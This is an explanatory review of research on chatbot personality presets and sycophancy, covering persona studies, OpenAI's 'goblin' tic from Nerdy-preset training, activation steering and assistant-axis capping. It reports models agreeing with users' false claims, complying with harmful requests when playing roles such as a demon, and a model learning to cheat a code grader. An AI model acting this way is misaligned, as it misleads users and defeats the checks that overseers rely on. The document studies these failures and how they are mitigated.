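A friendly mode can make a chatbot more agreeable, and so can an agreeable character. For *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 characters, including a trauma therapist and an executive who defends high drug prices. Thirteen open models with 0.6 to 20 billion weights played each character. Each model first rated the characters' agreeableness with a 40-item questionnaire about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then responded in character to 4,950 opinions, most ending with a phrase such as "Don't you agree?"

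In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87. GPT-OSS 20B showed the reverse, with a correlation of −0.48.

Correlations show how consistent a pattern is but not how large, so the researchers also split the characters into more and less agreeable halves. The table gives average agreement for five of the models, counting partial agreement or disagreement as half.

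| Model | No persona | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 24.6% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 61.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 39% | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The halves differ by less than the correlations might suggest. The reversal in GPT-OSS 20B is 1.5 points. The abstract reports a largest effect size of 2.33, for SmolLM3 3B, but the results table lists 0.46 for that model. The largest value in the table is 1.28, for OLMo 3 7B. This kind of effect size is the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread within them. OLMo's halves are less than 6 points apart, so its effect size is high mainly because its characters varied so little within each half.

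Most models agreed with the user less when playing a character than without one. In all nine models with a positive correlation, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed less than the model did without a persona. Llama's more agreeable characters agreed a quarter as often as Llama did by default. Shah and colleagues suggest that a persona gives the model an anchor. A simpler explanation is that characters such as a monk or a drug company executive have their own opinions, which give the model more reasons to disagree than it has as a general assistant.

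The results don't show that agreeable characters are less accurate, because most of the users' statements were opinions without a correct answer. A therapist character and a user may also agree because they share values. The researchers could separate sycophancy from shared values by having users argue the opposite view as well, since a sycophantic character would agree with both. They told the models to begin with a phrase such as "AGREE because" so that a program could extract the keyword. This let them score nearly 18 million replies, but the method can't detect when a friendly reply begins with "disagree" and then concedes the point.

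The lower agreement under most personas may not apply to a preset like ChatGPT's Friendly, which has no biography or opinions of its own.

### What users notice and what they prefer

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, first on benchmarks and then with people. They gave one version no persona prompt. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy above agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. They told the mildly sycophantic version to begin with agreement, raise concerns gently and treat pushback as a strong reason to move towards the user's view. They told the strongly sycophantic version never to say that the user was wrong.

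| Measure | Objective | No persona | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Accuracy after repeated challenges (TruthfulQA) | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 20.3% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 71.6% |
| Cleared both sides in the same dispute | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

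The last row shows how often the model found neither narrator at fault when it read two accounts of one conflict, each told from a different side.

The prompts changed accuracy by little more than a point on ordinary questions but by up to 73 points after a challenge. Both sycophantic prompts told the model to give way, so the table doesn't show that warmth alone causes sycophancy.

For the first user study, the researchers recruited 200 people in the United States and assigned each to one version. The participants discussed content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, then rated the chatbot on five-point scales. In a second study, 198 other people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the versions.

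People in the discussion study gave the objective version lower ratings. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. For satisfaction and trust, it averaged 3.76 and 3.73, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without a persona. Naveed and Fain call this the accuracy-approval gap. Each participant used only one version, so they did not choose between versions. They also did not rate the chatbot on the factual questions where it had been most or least accurate.

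The researchers never asked participants whether they had noticed sycophancy, so the ratings are only indirect evidence. The strongly sycophantic version did not differ significantly from the default in respect, satisfaction or trust, though it was far more likely to give way in the benchmarks. Participants may have missed the difference, or noticed it and not minded. Sycophancy is also hard to spot in a policy debate, because agreeing with someone about plastic bags isn't an obvious mistake.

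Participants' preference may have had more to do with tone than honesty, because the objective prompt also told the model to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers brief. Testing this would require a version that disagreed just as often but did so warmly.

The choice of version had little measurable effect on what people thought or wrote. They changed their opinion ratings in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they used. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the default, though this difference became uncertain after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. In the writing study, people who used the objective version added about 15 words to each email, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails were similar in quality.

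### How users try to prompt it away

Some users notice sycophancy and complain about it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, dating from July to December 2025. They found the posts by searching for terms related to flattery and agreement, so the collection can't show how common such complaints are among all users.

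The most obvious sign of sycophancy was praise for ordinary questions. Some people tested the chatbot by proposing a business idea they knew was bad, or by presenting their own work as someone else's. Others asked several chatbots the same question, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they reworded it. These methods can detect substantive sycophancy, while looking for compliments mainly detects social sycophancy.

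The researchers roughly estimated that 8% of the discussion concerned prompts or custom instructions meant to reduce the problem. Users chose a different personality from the settings menu, asked ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, or described the replies they wanted rather than the habits they disliked. One user replaced "You are" with "Be" in the instructions and reported a much more robotic tone. Another had stopped hinting at the preferred answer. This user said ChatGPT leaned towards alarm when asked whether bananas might have caused a bad reaction, but gave a balanced answer to a neutral question about their benefits and drawbacks.

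Noshin and colleagues did not test whether these methods work. In Naveed and Fain's study, the objective prompt raised accuracy under pressure by 22 points over the default, which is better evidence for telling the model how to handle disagreement. Neutral questions have a different advantage in that they give the model no stated opinion to agree with.

Some people want to keep the validation. Some Reddit users said it had helped them through trauma, isolation or a mental health crisis, while others described becoming dependent on it. A warm mode can serve the first group without endorsing false claims only if warmth can be separated from agreement.

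### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was meant to improve the model's default personality but made it overly agreeable. OpenAI later said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. Training on user ratings can reward agreement if people rate agreeable replies highly, as they did in Naveed and Fain's discussions. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the withdrawal as a sign that deployed products already face this problem.

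The episode is weaker evidence about personality modes than the prompt experiments are, because the update changed the model's weights. That may have altered many behaviors at once, and outsiders could not run the same weights with and without the new personality. Training can also have stronger effects than a prompt, as it did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments.

A prompt may also have contributed to GPT-4o's behaviour. One Reddit user quoted by Noshin and colleagues blamed a passage in an earlier system prompt that told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. The passage resembles the instruction that xAI blamed for some of Grok's posts, but the Reddit user had no test showing that it caused the flattery.

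### Training or prompting for warmth and honesty together

Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warmer will make it less accurate. They suggest that models may have learned to link warmth with inaccuracy from people, who often avoid contradicting those they want to comfort, or from raters who reward pleasant answers over correct ones. If so, the link might be weakened by training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, or by using a reward signal that scores warmth and accuracy together.

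Shi and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They built 4,803 training examples similar to their test tasks and assigned a tone to each subject: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm for questions that invite sycophancy, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. They compared this adaptive training with training on warm replies throughout.

The adaptive version resisted pressure to contradict its own beliefs better than the warm version did. Llama scored 42% on that test after adaptive training and 27% after warm training, and the other two models also did better with adaptive training. Both of Llama's scores were below its original 50%. Adaptive training also lowered Llama's programming score by 11 points, and its replies were less empathetic than those from uniform warmth in nearly every comparison.

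After training with the adaptive method, Llama resisted the user's preferred answer in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%, but it still went along with the user more than 90% of the time. The training examples came from collections related to the tests, which may have made the method look more general than it is. The results show that a model's warmth can vary, but they do not show that these small models could be warm and honest at the same time.

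#### Tests on current models

The strongest evidence that a prompt can combine the two comes from newer systems. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 500 simulated conversations. In each, another model played a user who sent five messages and adapted to the replies. One user, anxious about a performance review, kept pressing the chatbot to justify manipulating test data.

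An AI judge scored each conversation separately for sycophancy and for how well the model acknowledged the user's feelings and choices. A model could fail by endorsing the manipulation, ignoring the anxiety, or both. With an ordinary prompt, the models showed sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to provoke it. Nearly all the failures the judge cited came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

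A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4% and GPT-6-Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. But the models also became colder. In the scenarios that tested how they responded to feelings, Gemini's failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8% and GPT-6-Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%.

The researchers then wrote a prompt that kept the rules about holding a position but replaced the neutral tone with proportionate warmth and told the model to acknowledge what the user had disclosed. When they tested it on four models, sycophancy fell to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6-Astra, and roughly halved for the other two. No model failed more than two of the 110 scenarios about feelings.

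This result contradicts the idea that a warm prompt must make a model more sycophantic than its default. However, the accuracy prompt still produced 5 to 18 points less sycophancy than the warm one. Warmth may explain some of that gap, but the prompts differed in other ways too. Pulipaka and colleagues also tuned the warm prompt by hand to do well under their own scoring rules, so it may work less well in other conversations.

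A remedy for sycophancy must also leave the model able to revise its answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that measures against sycophancy can weaken this ability. Pulipaka and colleagues included scenarios in which the user eventually produced good evidence, and the judge found no case of a model wrongly refusing to update under either the ordinary prompt or the accuracy prompt. A company could test a friendly preset the same way, with upset users of whom some are right and some are wrong.

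## The Nerdy preset and the spread of goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked OpenAI to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT was writing "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1 came out, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI later traced the increase to its training for the Nerdy preset, which had changed replies not only for the few users who selected the preset but also for people who never had.

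### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The first increase did not especially alarm OpenAI. With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a bigger one, and a second analysis found that creature words were especially common in chats using Nerdy. In the preset's system prompt, OpenAI told the model to passionately promote truth, the scientific method and critical thinking, to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. The parts of the prompt OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

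OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and the words "goblin" and "gremlin" became less common in GPT-5.4's replies. But GPT-5.5, which never offered Nerdy, used them more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI employees noticed the increase as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, the company's programming agent.

### How OpenAI traced the habit

Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so its share of the mentions was about 27 times its share of the traffic. The gap between Nerdy and the other settings was larger still, because the remaining 97.5% of responses contained only 33.3% of the mentions:

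(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

On average, then, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as a response under the other settings.

The prompt could explain some of this concentration, but the word was also becoming more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined its reinforcement learning. It used Codex to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage Nerdy's style tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Differences in subject matter can't explain this, since both kinds of output came from the same task. However, the outputs with these words may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured playfulness in general rather than the words themselves. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores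 were.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading, it tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The habit could spread this way and still be concentrated in Nerdy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 ordinary responses contain one goblin and 10,000 Nerdy responses contain 78. If training triples both numbers to 3 and 234, ordinary users see three times as many goblins as before, but the Nerdy rate is still 78 times the ordinary rate.

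OpenAI concluded that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training, which seems about right. It did not describe a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so something else in the training could have raised both rates. It also published only relative figures, so it is unknown how many goblins a typical user saw.

### The feedback loop and the fixes

OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive word. The model then uses that word more often in later practice replies. OpenAI uses some of those replies for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate them and makes it even more likely to use the word.

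Reusing a model's replies as training data can spread a habit beyond the prompt that first encouraged it. If the examples no longer include the Nerdy prompt, the model learns to use "goblin" in ordinary answers. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the original reward may also have affected it, and OpenAI doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the reused replies.

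Besides retiring Nerdy, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured creatures and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to talk about such creatures, which suppressed the habit without removing it from the weights. Outsiders noticed the instruction, and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the academic Ethan Mollick as assuming that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. OpenAI apparently agreed, because it published a command for anyone who wants to "let the creatures run free" by starting Codex without the instruction.

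The case shows that a verbal habit rewarded in one mode can appear in others. OpenAI did not report a change in reasoning, but it was counting words and described no tests of whether the answers' accuracy had changed.

### A small-scale reconstruction

OpenAI's account prompted a controlled experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), described in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They generated thousands of replies that all mentioned goblins and used them to fine-tune copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each copy on the same replies but with one of 15 system prompts, including the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt. They then counted how often each copy mentioned goblins under its training prompt and under other prompts.

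When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When the training prompt was Nerdy's opening sentence, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the rate was about 62 percentage points higher than under others. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely a prompt's character resembles the model's default character, which they measured in the models' internal activations before training. The further a prompt was from the default, the less the habit tended to spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

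Training under the Nerdy sentence alone therefore didn't reproduce what happened to ChatGPT. The researchers came closer in a second experiment, where they trained the model first with no system prompt and then under a persona. They repeated this two-stage training for agreement, measured by how often the model confirmed a user's wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem. The table gives averages over three personas.

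| Training | Goblins, same persona | Goblins, other prompts | Wrong answers confirmed, same persona | Wrong answers confirmed, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under the persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% | 67.1% | 46.1% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% | 60.5% | 52.3% |
| No system prompt, then the persona | 72.8% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

Training under a persona alone produced almost no mentions of goblins under other prompts. When the default character already had the habit, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits OpenAI's loop, in which reused replies could carry the word into the default character and further Nerdy training could then strengthen the habit everywhere. The match is loose because Zhao and colleagues taught small models the habit by imitation, while the habit in OpenAI's models began with a reward.

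### Why agreement would be harder to detect

Even a habit as noticeable as mentioning goblins could be missed in testing. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong forum post published just before OpenAI's explanation, describes an hour spent trying to provoke it. Five GPT models were each asked ten times for a creature starting with "G", ten times for a favourite word, and ten times for topics to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin in any test. The author took this as evidence against a training artifact, which turned out to be the cause. The tests probably failed because the model tended to use goblins as metaphors, which a one-word answer leaves no room for. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had much more traffic and could plot the rise of creature words from one GPT model to the next.

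If the Nerdy reward had favoured agreement with the user instead, there would have been no odd word to search for. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that phrase counts measure only surface language. To detect sycophancy, someone has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. OpenAI had to check context even for animal words, since most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. Legitimate agreement would be far harder to separate from sycophancy, because users are often right.

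Excessive agreement also has a much higher baseline rate than mentions of goblins, so an increase is harder to notice. Suppose a model accepts 30% of users' mistaken claims and training raises this to 33%. A tester would need about 3,800 questions with known answers for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. The word "goblin" was rare enough that a few uses looked strange. Zhao and colleagues don't give the untrained model's rate of agreement, so nobody can tell from the table above how much of the 46.1% under other prompts came from the training.

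Filtering the training data would be harder too. In the agreement experiment, the user was right in every training example and the model praised the user for it. A filter that removed false statements would have kept every example. Yet after this training, the model confirmed wrong answers 67.1% of the time under the training persona, 21 percentage points more than under other prompts.

OpenAI has already missed a change of this kind. Wu and colleagues note that its standard evaluations and preference signals did not catch the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Users noticed it, as Nolan (2025) reported at the time in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*. But that flattery was blatant, and users might never have complained about a slight increase in agreement. The goblin investigation began with complaints about overfamiliarity, a social trait,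 but OpenAI's published account traces the spread of the words and doesn't cover what happened to the overfamiliarity.

One remedy doesn't require anybody to know which trait to look for. While training a model under a persona, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for any change in its replies without a system prompt. In the notation used earlier, with P₀ for the original model and P_θ for the one in training, they minimised

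training loss under the persona + average over q of KL(P₀(a | q) ‖ P_θ(a | q))

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the KL penalty cut Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%. The rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61.0%.

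The penalty may be less selective in reinforcement learning, where ChatGPT's goblin mentions began. In a separate test, Qwen learned to cheat an automatic code grader in about half of its answers. A version of the penalty nearly eliminated the cheating, even under the training prompt, and kept most of the gain in accuracy. That suits cheating, which is unwanted under any prompt, but a company that wanted a playful Nerdy would have to check that the penalty didn't also suppress the playfulness.

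### Trained personas against prompted ones

OpenAI both trained for the Nerdy preset and wrote a prompt for it, so the goblin case can't show how training and prompting differ. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods directly in *Open Character Training*. They trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, humorous, loving and sycophantic ones, into three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

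Each persona began as a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one included "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". GLM 4.5 Air answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the model being trained answered them without it. The researchers then trained that model to favour GLM's answers over its own.

In the next stage, the partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as letters, diary entries and biographies, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tuned it on these texts, which added details that the constitution hadn't specified. They left the constitution out of the training data, so the finished persona didn't need a prompt.

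To test how well the personas persisted, researchers added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 requests and had a classifier guess the persona behind each reply. Prompted personas frequently reverted to a generic helpful assistant. On average, trained personas were easier to recognise than those produced by prompting or activation steering.

This robustness is partly a defect in a personality menu. One of the eight instructions was "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style", which a user might sincerely ask for. If the persona persists after that request, the user doesn't get what they asked for. Goblins in the replies of people who never chose Nerdy are a milder form of the same problem. A mode also has to stop when the user switches it off, which is a reason to implement it with a prompt.

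Replies from the trained personas may be better written. An AI judge, GLM 4.5 Air, found them more coherent than replies from the prompted versions in 89.2% of comparisons for Llama and 93.4% for Qwen. For Gemma the figure was 56.5%, with a standard error of 6.2 points, so there was no clear difference. GLM 4.5 Air had also supplied the preferred answers in training, and it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity and suggest using human raters.

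They also say that character training changes "manner over content" and has little effect on ability unless a constitution calls for one. Their results mostly support this, with an exception they don't discuss. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with one devoted to human flourishing. With a standard error of 1.2 points, these drops are unlikely to be due to chance. With the loving persona, Llama's score hardly changed and Gemma's rose slightly. They ran these tests on only three of the 11 personas, not including the sarcastic and humorous ones, which are closest to a commercial preset.

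Training can also match prompting in one model and fall short in another. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave four models a constitution describing caution with money and other resources, first as a prompt and then through training. The two Gemma models chose the suitably cautious option about as often after training as with the prompt, while the two Qwen models improved much less. When the format of the decisions changed, though, the best trained version of each Qwen model did better than the prompted one.

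Dhoot and colleagues meant these personas to change judgement, but the training changed more of it than they had intended. All four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which the researchers found by testing for traits they had not set out to train.

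## Attempts to change style without changing content

Prompting and training both act on the model that composes the answer, so either can change the content along with the tone. An engineer could instead have one model write the answer and a second adjust the tone, or look inside a single model for whatever controls tone and change only that.

### Writing first, restyling afterwards

*A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (Wampfler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Digital Einstein, an animated character who talks with visitors. Visitors can adjust the character's personality with five sliders, for vibrancy, conscientiousness, decency, artificiality and neuroticism. A language model composes each reply, and GPT-4o then rewrites it to match the sliders. The rewriting adds about one second to a delay of nearly five seconds.

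The purest form of this design draws a draft d from P(d | q), without the persona, and then draws the final answer from P(a | d, p). The draft is complete before the persona is applied, so a sarcastic mode can't disrupt a calculation in it. If the draft correctly gives nine months as the time the would-be baker's savings will last, the final reply will contain that figure unless the rewriter changes it.

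The rewriter can still change the judgement. "Your savings last only nine months, so don't resign yet" might become "You've got a good nine months, so maybe hold off for a bit!" The figure is the same, but the warning is weaker. A terse rewriter might drop a condition, and a playful one might add a false embellishment. The persona can also influence the first model through the conversation history if that contains the rewritten replies. Storing the drafts instead would prevent this, but the model would then have no record of what the user read.

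Digital Einstein does not fully separate style from content, because the prompt for the first model, which drafts the replies, already sets a persona and tone. The researchers ran 635 sessions at two public events and took measurements including reply length and how quickly topics changed. They did not report whether rewriting the drafts preserved their content.

Rewriting can also make a model miss instructions. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), a small model either described pictures directly in a requested style or described them first and then rewrote the text. Rewriting did not clearly improve the style, and only 63.5% of the rewritten descriptions were in the requested format, compared with 89.5% of the direct ones. A larger model would probably miss fewer instructions. A company could add a third step that compares each final reply with its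 draft, but it would have to check that the warnings are as strong as in the draft, as well as that the facts are the same.

### Adding a trait to the activations

The alternative is activation steering, which Kocielnik and colleagues used in their risk-taking experiments. It changes the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a token. To find a pattern for cheerfulness, researchers have the model answer the same questions under a cheerful instruction and an opposite one, then subtract the averages:

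v = average activations under the trait instruction − average under the opposite instruction

Adding αv to the model's activations h while it writes a new reply strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative.

Suppose a model had only two numbers per token, one for cheerfulness and one for agreement with the user. If the averages are (5, 2) under the cheerful instruction and (1, 1) under the flat one, the difference, v, is (4, 1). For a token with activations (2, 3), setting α to 0.5 gives (2, 3) + (2, 0.5) = (4, 3.5). Cheerfulness rises by 2, but agreement also rises by 0.5 because the cheerful replies used to build the vector were also more agreeable. Using (4, 0) instead would leave agreement unchanged. Real models have thousands of unlabeled numbers per layer, so it isn't obvious which ones to set to zero.

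Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned this subtraction into a standard procedure. According to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), it uses five pairs of opposing system prompts and 20 questions, which gives 200 replies for each trait. Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so the subtraction largely removes the subject matter, but not other habits that cheerful replies share. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) notes that such vectors often mix style with meaning.

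#### What it costs

Izawa and colleagues tested how this kind of steering affects coherence and exam scores in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using vectors for six traits, including humour, passion, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. An AI judge scored the replies for coherence, meaning that they were clear and free of confusion or invented content. Coherence fell as the steering grew stronger, and fell fastest when the researchers amplified a trait. Yet MMLU scores moved by no more than 0.5% for every trait except making things up, even at strengths that made the model's ordinary replies incoherent. The models trained to be warmer also kept steady exam scores despite a problem in their ordinary replies.

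Other methods do lower exam scores. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested steering by features, which are smaller patterns that researchers extract from a model's activations. Making an 8-billion-parameter Llama model humorous cut its MMLU accuracy from 66.1% to 32.2%, while making it concise cut it only to 60.8%. Simple prompting lowered accuracy far less than the humorous steering did, so changing a model's activations is not necessarily more precise than adding a sentence to the system prompt.

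The damage varies between models. In *Persona Matters* (2026), steering towards various traits changed the quality of short answers by an average of 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Qwen3-4B, but by only 0.021 for Qwen3-32B. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), steering models towards different personas at different points in their reasoning slightly improved three models' scores on a harder version of MMLU, but lowered Phi-4-reasoning's score from 53.0% to 38.5%.

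*PERSONA* (2026) reports no loss of accuracy on MMLU from a method that sets the steering strength for each question. The method set this strength near zero for exam questions, so it preserved accuracy much as PRISM's gate did, by mostly leaving the personality out.

### The assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* applied the same subtraction to whole characters. It had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. It then subtracted the average activations across the roles from the average for the model's default character. The resulting direction measures how closely the model resembles that default character.

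Some common personality modes would probably differ a lot from that default. In Llama 3.3 70B, "sarcastic", "irreverent" and "flippant" were among the five traits least like the default character, and "patient", "diplomatic" and "supportive" were among the five most like it. If ChatGPT's models are similar, Cynical requires a bigger change of character than Friendly does.

Changing a model's character can affect its tone and also how often it complies with harmful requests. In one experiment, researchers gave models a role and an unrelated question, then followed up with a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the default character, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though both roles were about equally far from the default.

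To keep a model near its default, the researchers set a floor on the axis, a method they call activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the floor, the rule is

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h·v is the model's position on the axis. With a floor of 3, a position of 1 rises to 3, while a position of 5 stays where it is. The researchers applied the rule to eight of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

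Capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to extract harmful answers. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well capping works. The floor also needs to be adjusted for each language, since *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that values set in English did not transfer.

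Capping protects the default character but doesn't separate style from content. It might also weaken a harmless sarcastic mode, because sarcasm departs from that default. The tests covered harm and ability, not whether the model would keep a tone the user requested.

### Three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering damages coherence because it acts on the residual stream, the running total of the outputs from every part of the model. That total carries facts and grammar as well as persona, so they looked for the parts that add the persona.

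The researchers computed a persona vector before and after each model component and compared the directions. In both models, the direction changed sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed almost constant. An attention layer contains a few dozen heads, each of which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. In each model, the same three heads contributed most to the persona vectors for all six traits, and the researchers named them Style Modulation Heads.

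To steer the model, they added the trait vector only to the outputs of these three heads. They compared methods by the average trait score, out of 100, that each could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for the usual method of steering the residual stream. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

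Steering the heads therefore preserved coherence much better. It also did the least damage overall on tests of knowledge and instruction following when the researchers suppressed a trait or amplified an ordinary personality trait such as humour. When they amplified evil, sycophancy or making things up, the usual method sometimes did less damage on those tests.

Another experiment is more relevant to personality modes because its persona came from a system prompt. The researchers switched off the most influential attention heads in Qwen, starting with the three in layer 20 and then moving to two other layers. The persona faded quickly, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. A prompted persona therefore depends heavily on a few components, and the model can answer exam questions without them.

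The name "Style Modulation Heads" is too narrow, because the same three heads also drive sycophancy and fabrication, which change what a reply asserts. They seem to help express whatever character the prompt describes, including its unreliable habits. Such heads may be harder to isolate in bigger models, since the researchers found them spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

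### How early the traits form

These traits begin to form during pretraining, before companies train a chatbot's personality. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints saved during OLMo-3 7B's pretraining. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of that training. Earlier versions of the model wrote too poorly to test, so the traits may have formed sooner.

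The traits developed at different rates. The effect of the evil vector levelled off early, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The early vectors only roughly matched the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Even so, vectors from the unfinished model could steer the finished chatbot. Later training mainly changed how strongly the model expressed each trait.

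These results suggest one reason tone and content are hard to separate. A model learns its early traits from ordinary text, in which rude people are often hostile and flatterers often agree. The vectors for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during training, and the researchers think the two traits may be intertwined. They did not trace any vector to particular training texts, so this explanation is a guess.

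### Flattery, false agreement and warmth

Whether a friendly mode can avoid sycophancy depends partly on whether the model represents flattery and false agreement separately. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, using simple factual and arithmetic questions that the models could answer correctly. In one example, the user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and a model could accept the error, praise the user, or do both. The researchers computed separate vectors for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true claims and praising the user.

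In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, but their cosine similarity fell from about 0.99 to 0.07 by layer 25. Praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout. Strengthening the false-agreement vector changed false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points and each of the other two behaviours by an average of about 1 point at most. The behaviours separated less cleanly in Llama 3.1 8B, where the praise vector changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

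This supports the distinction between social and substantive sycophancy. But the praise in this experiment consisted of phrases such as "You are brilliant", which are easier to separate from an answer than a warm tone throughout the reply.

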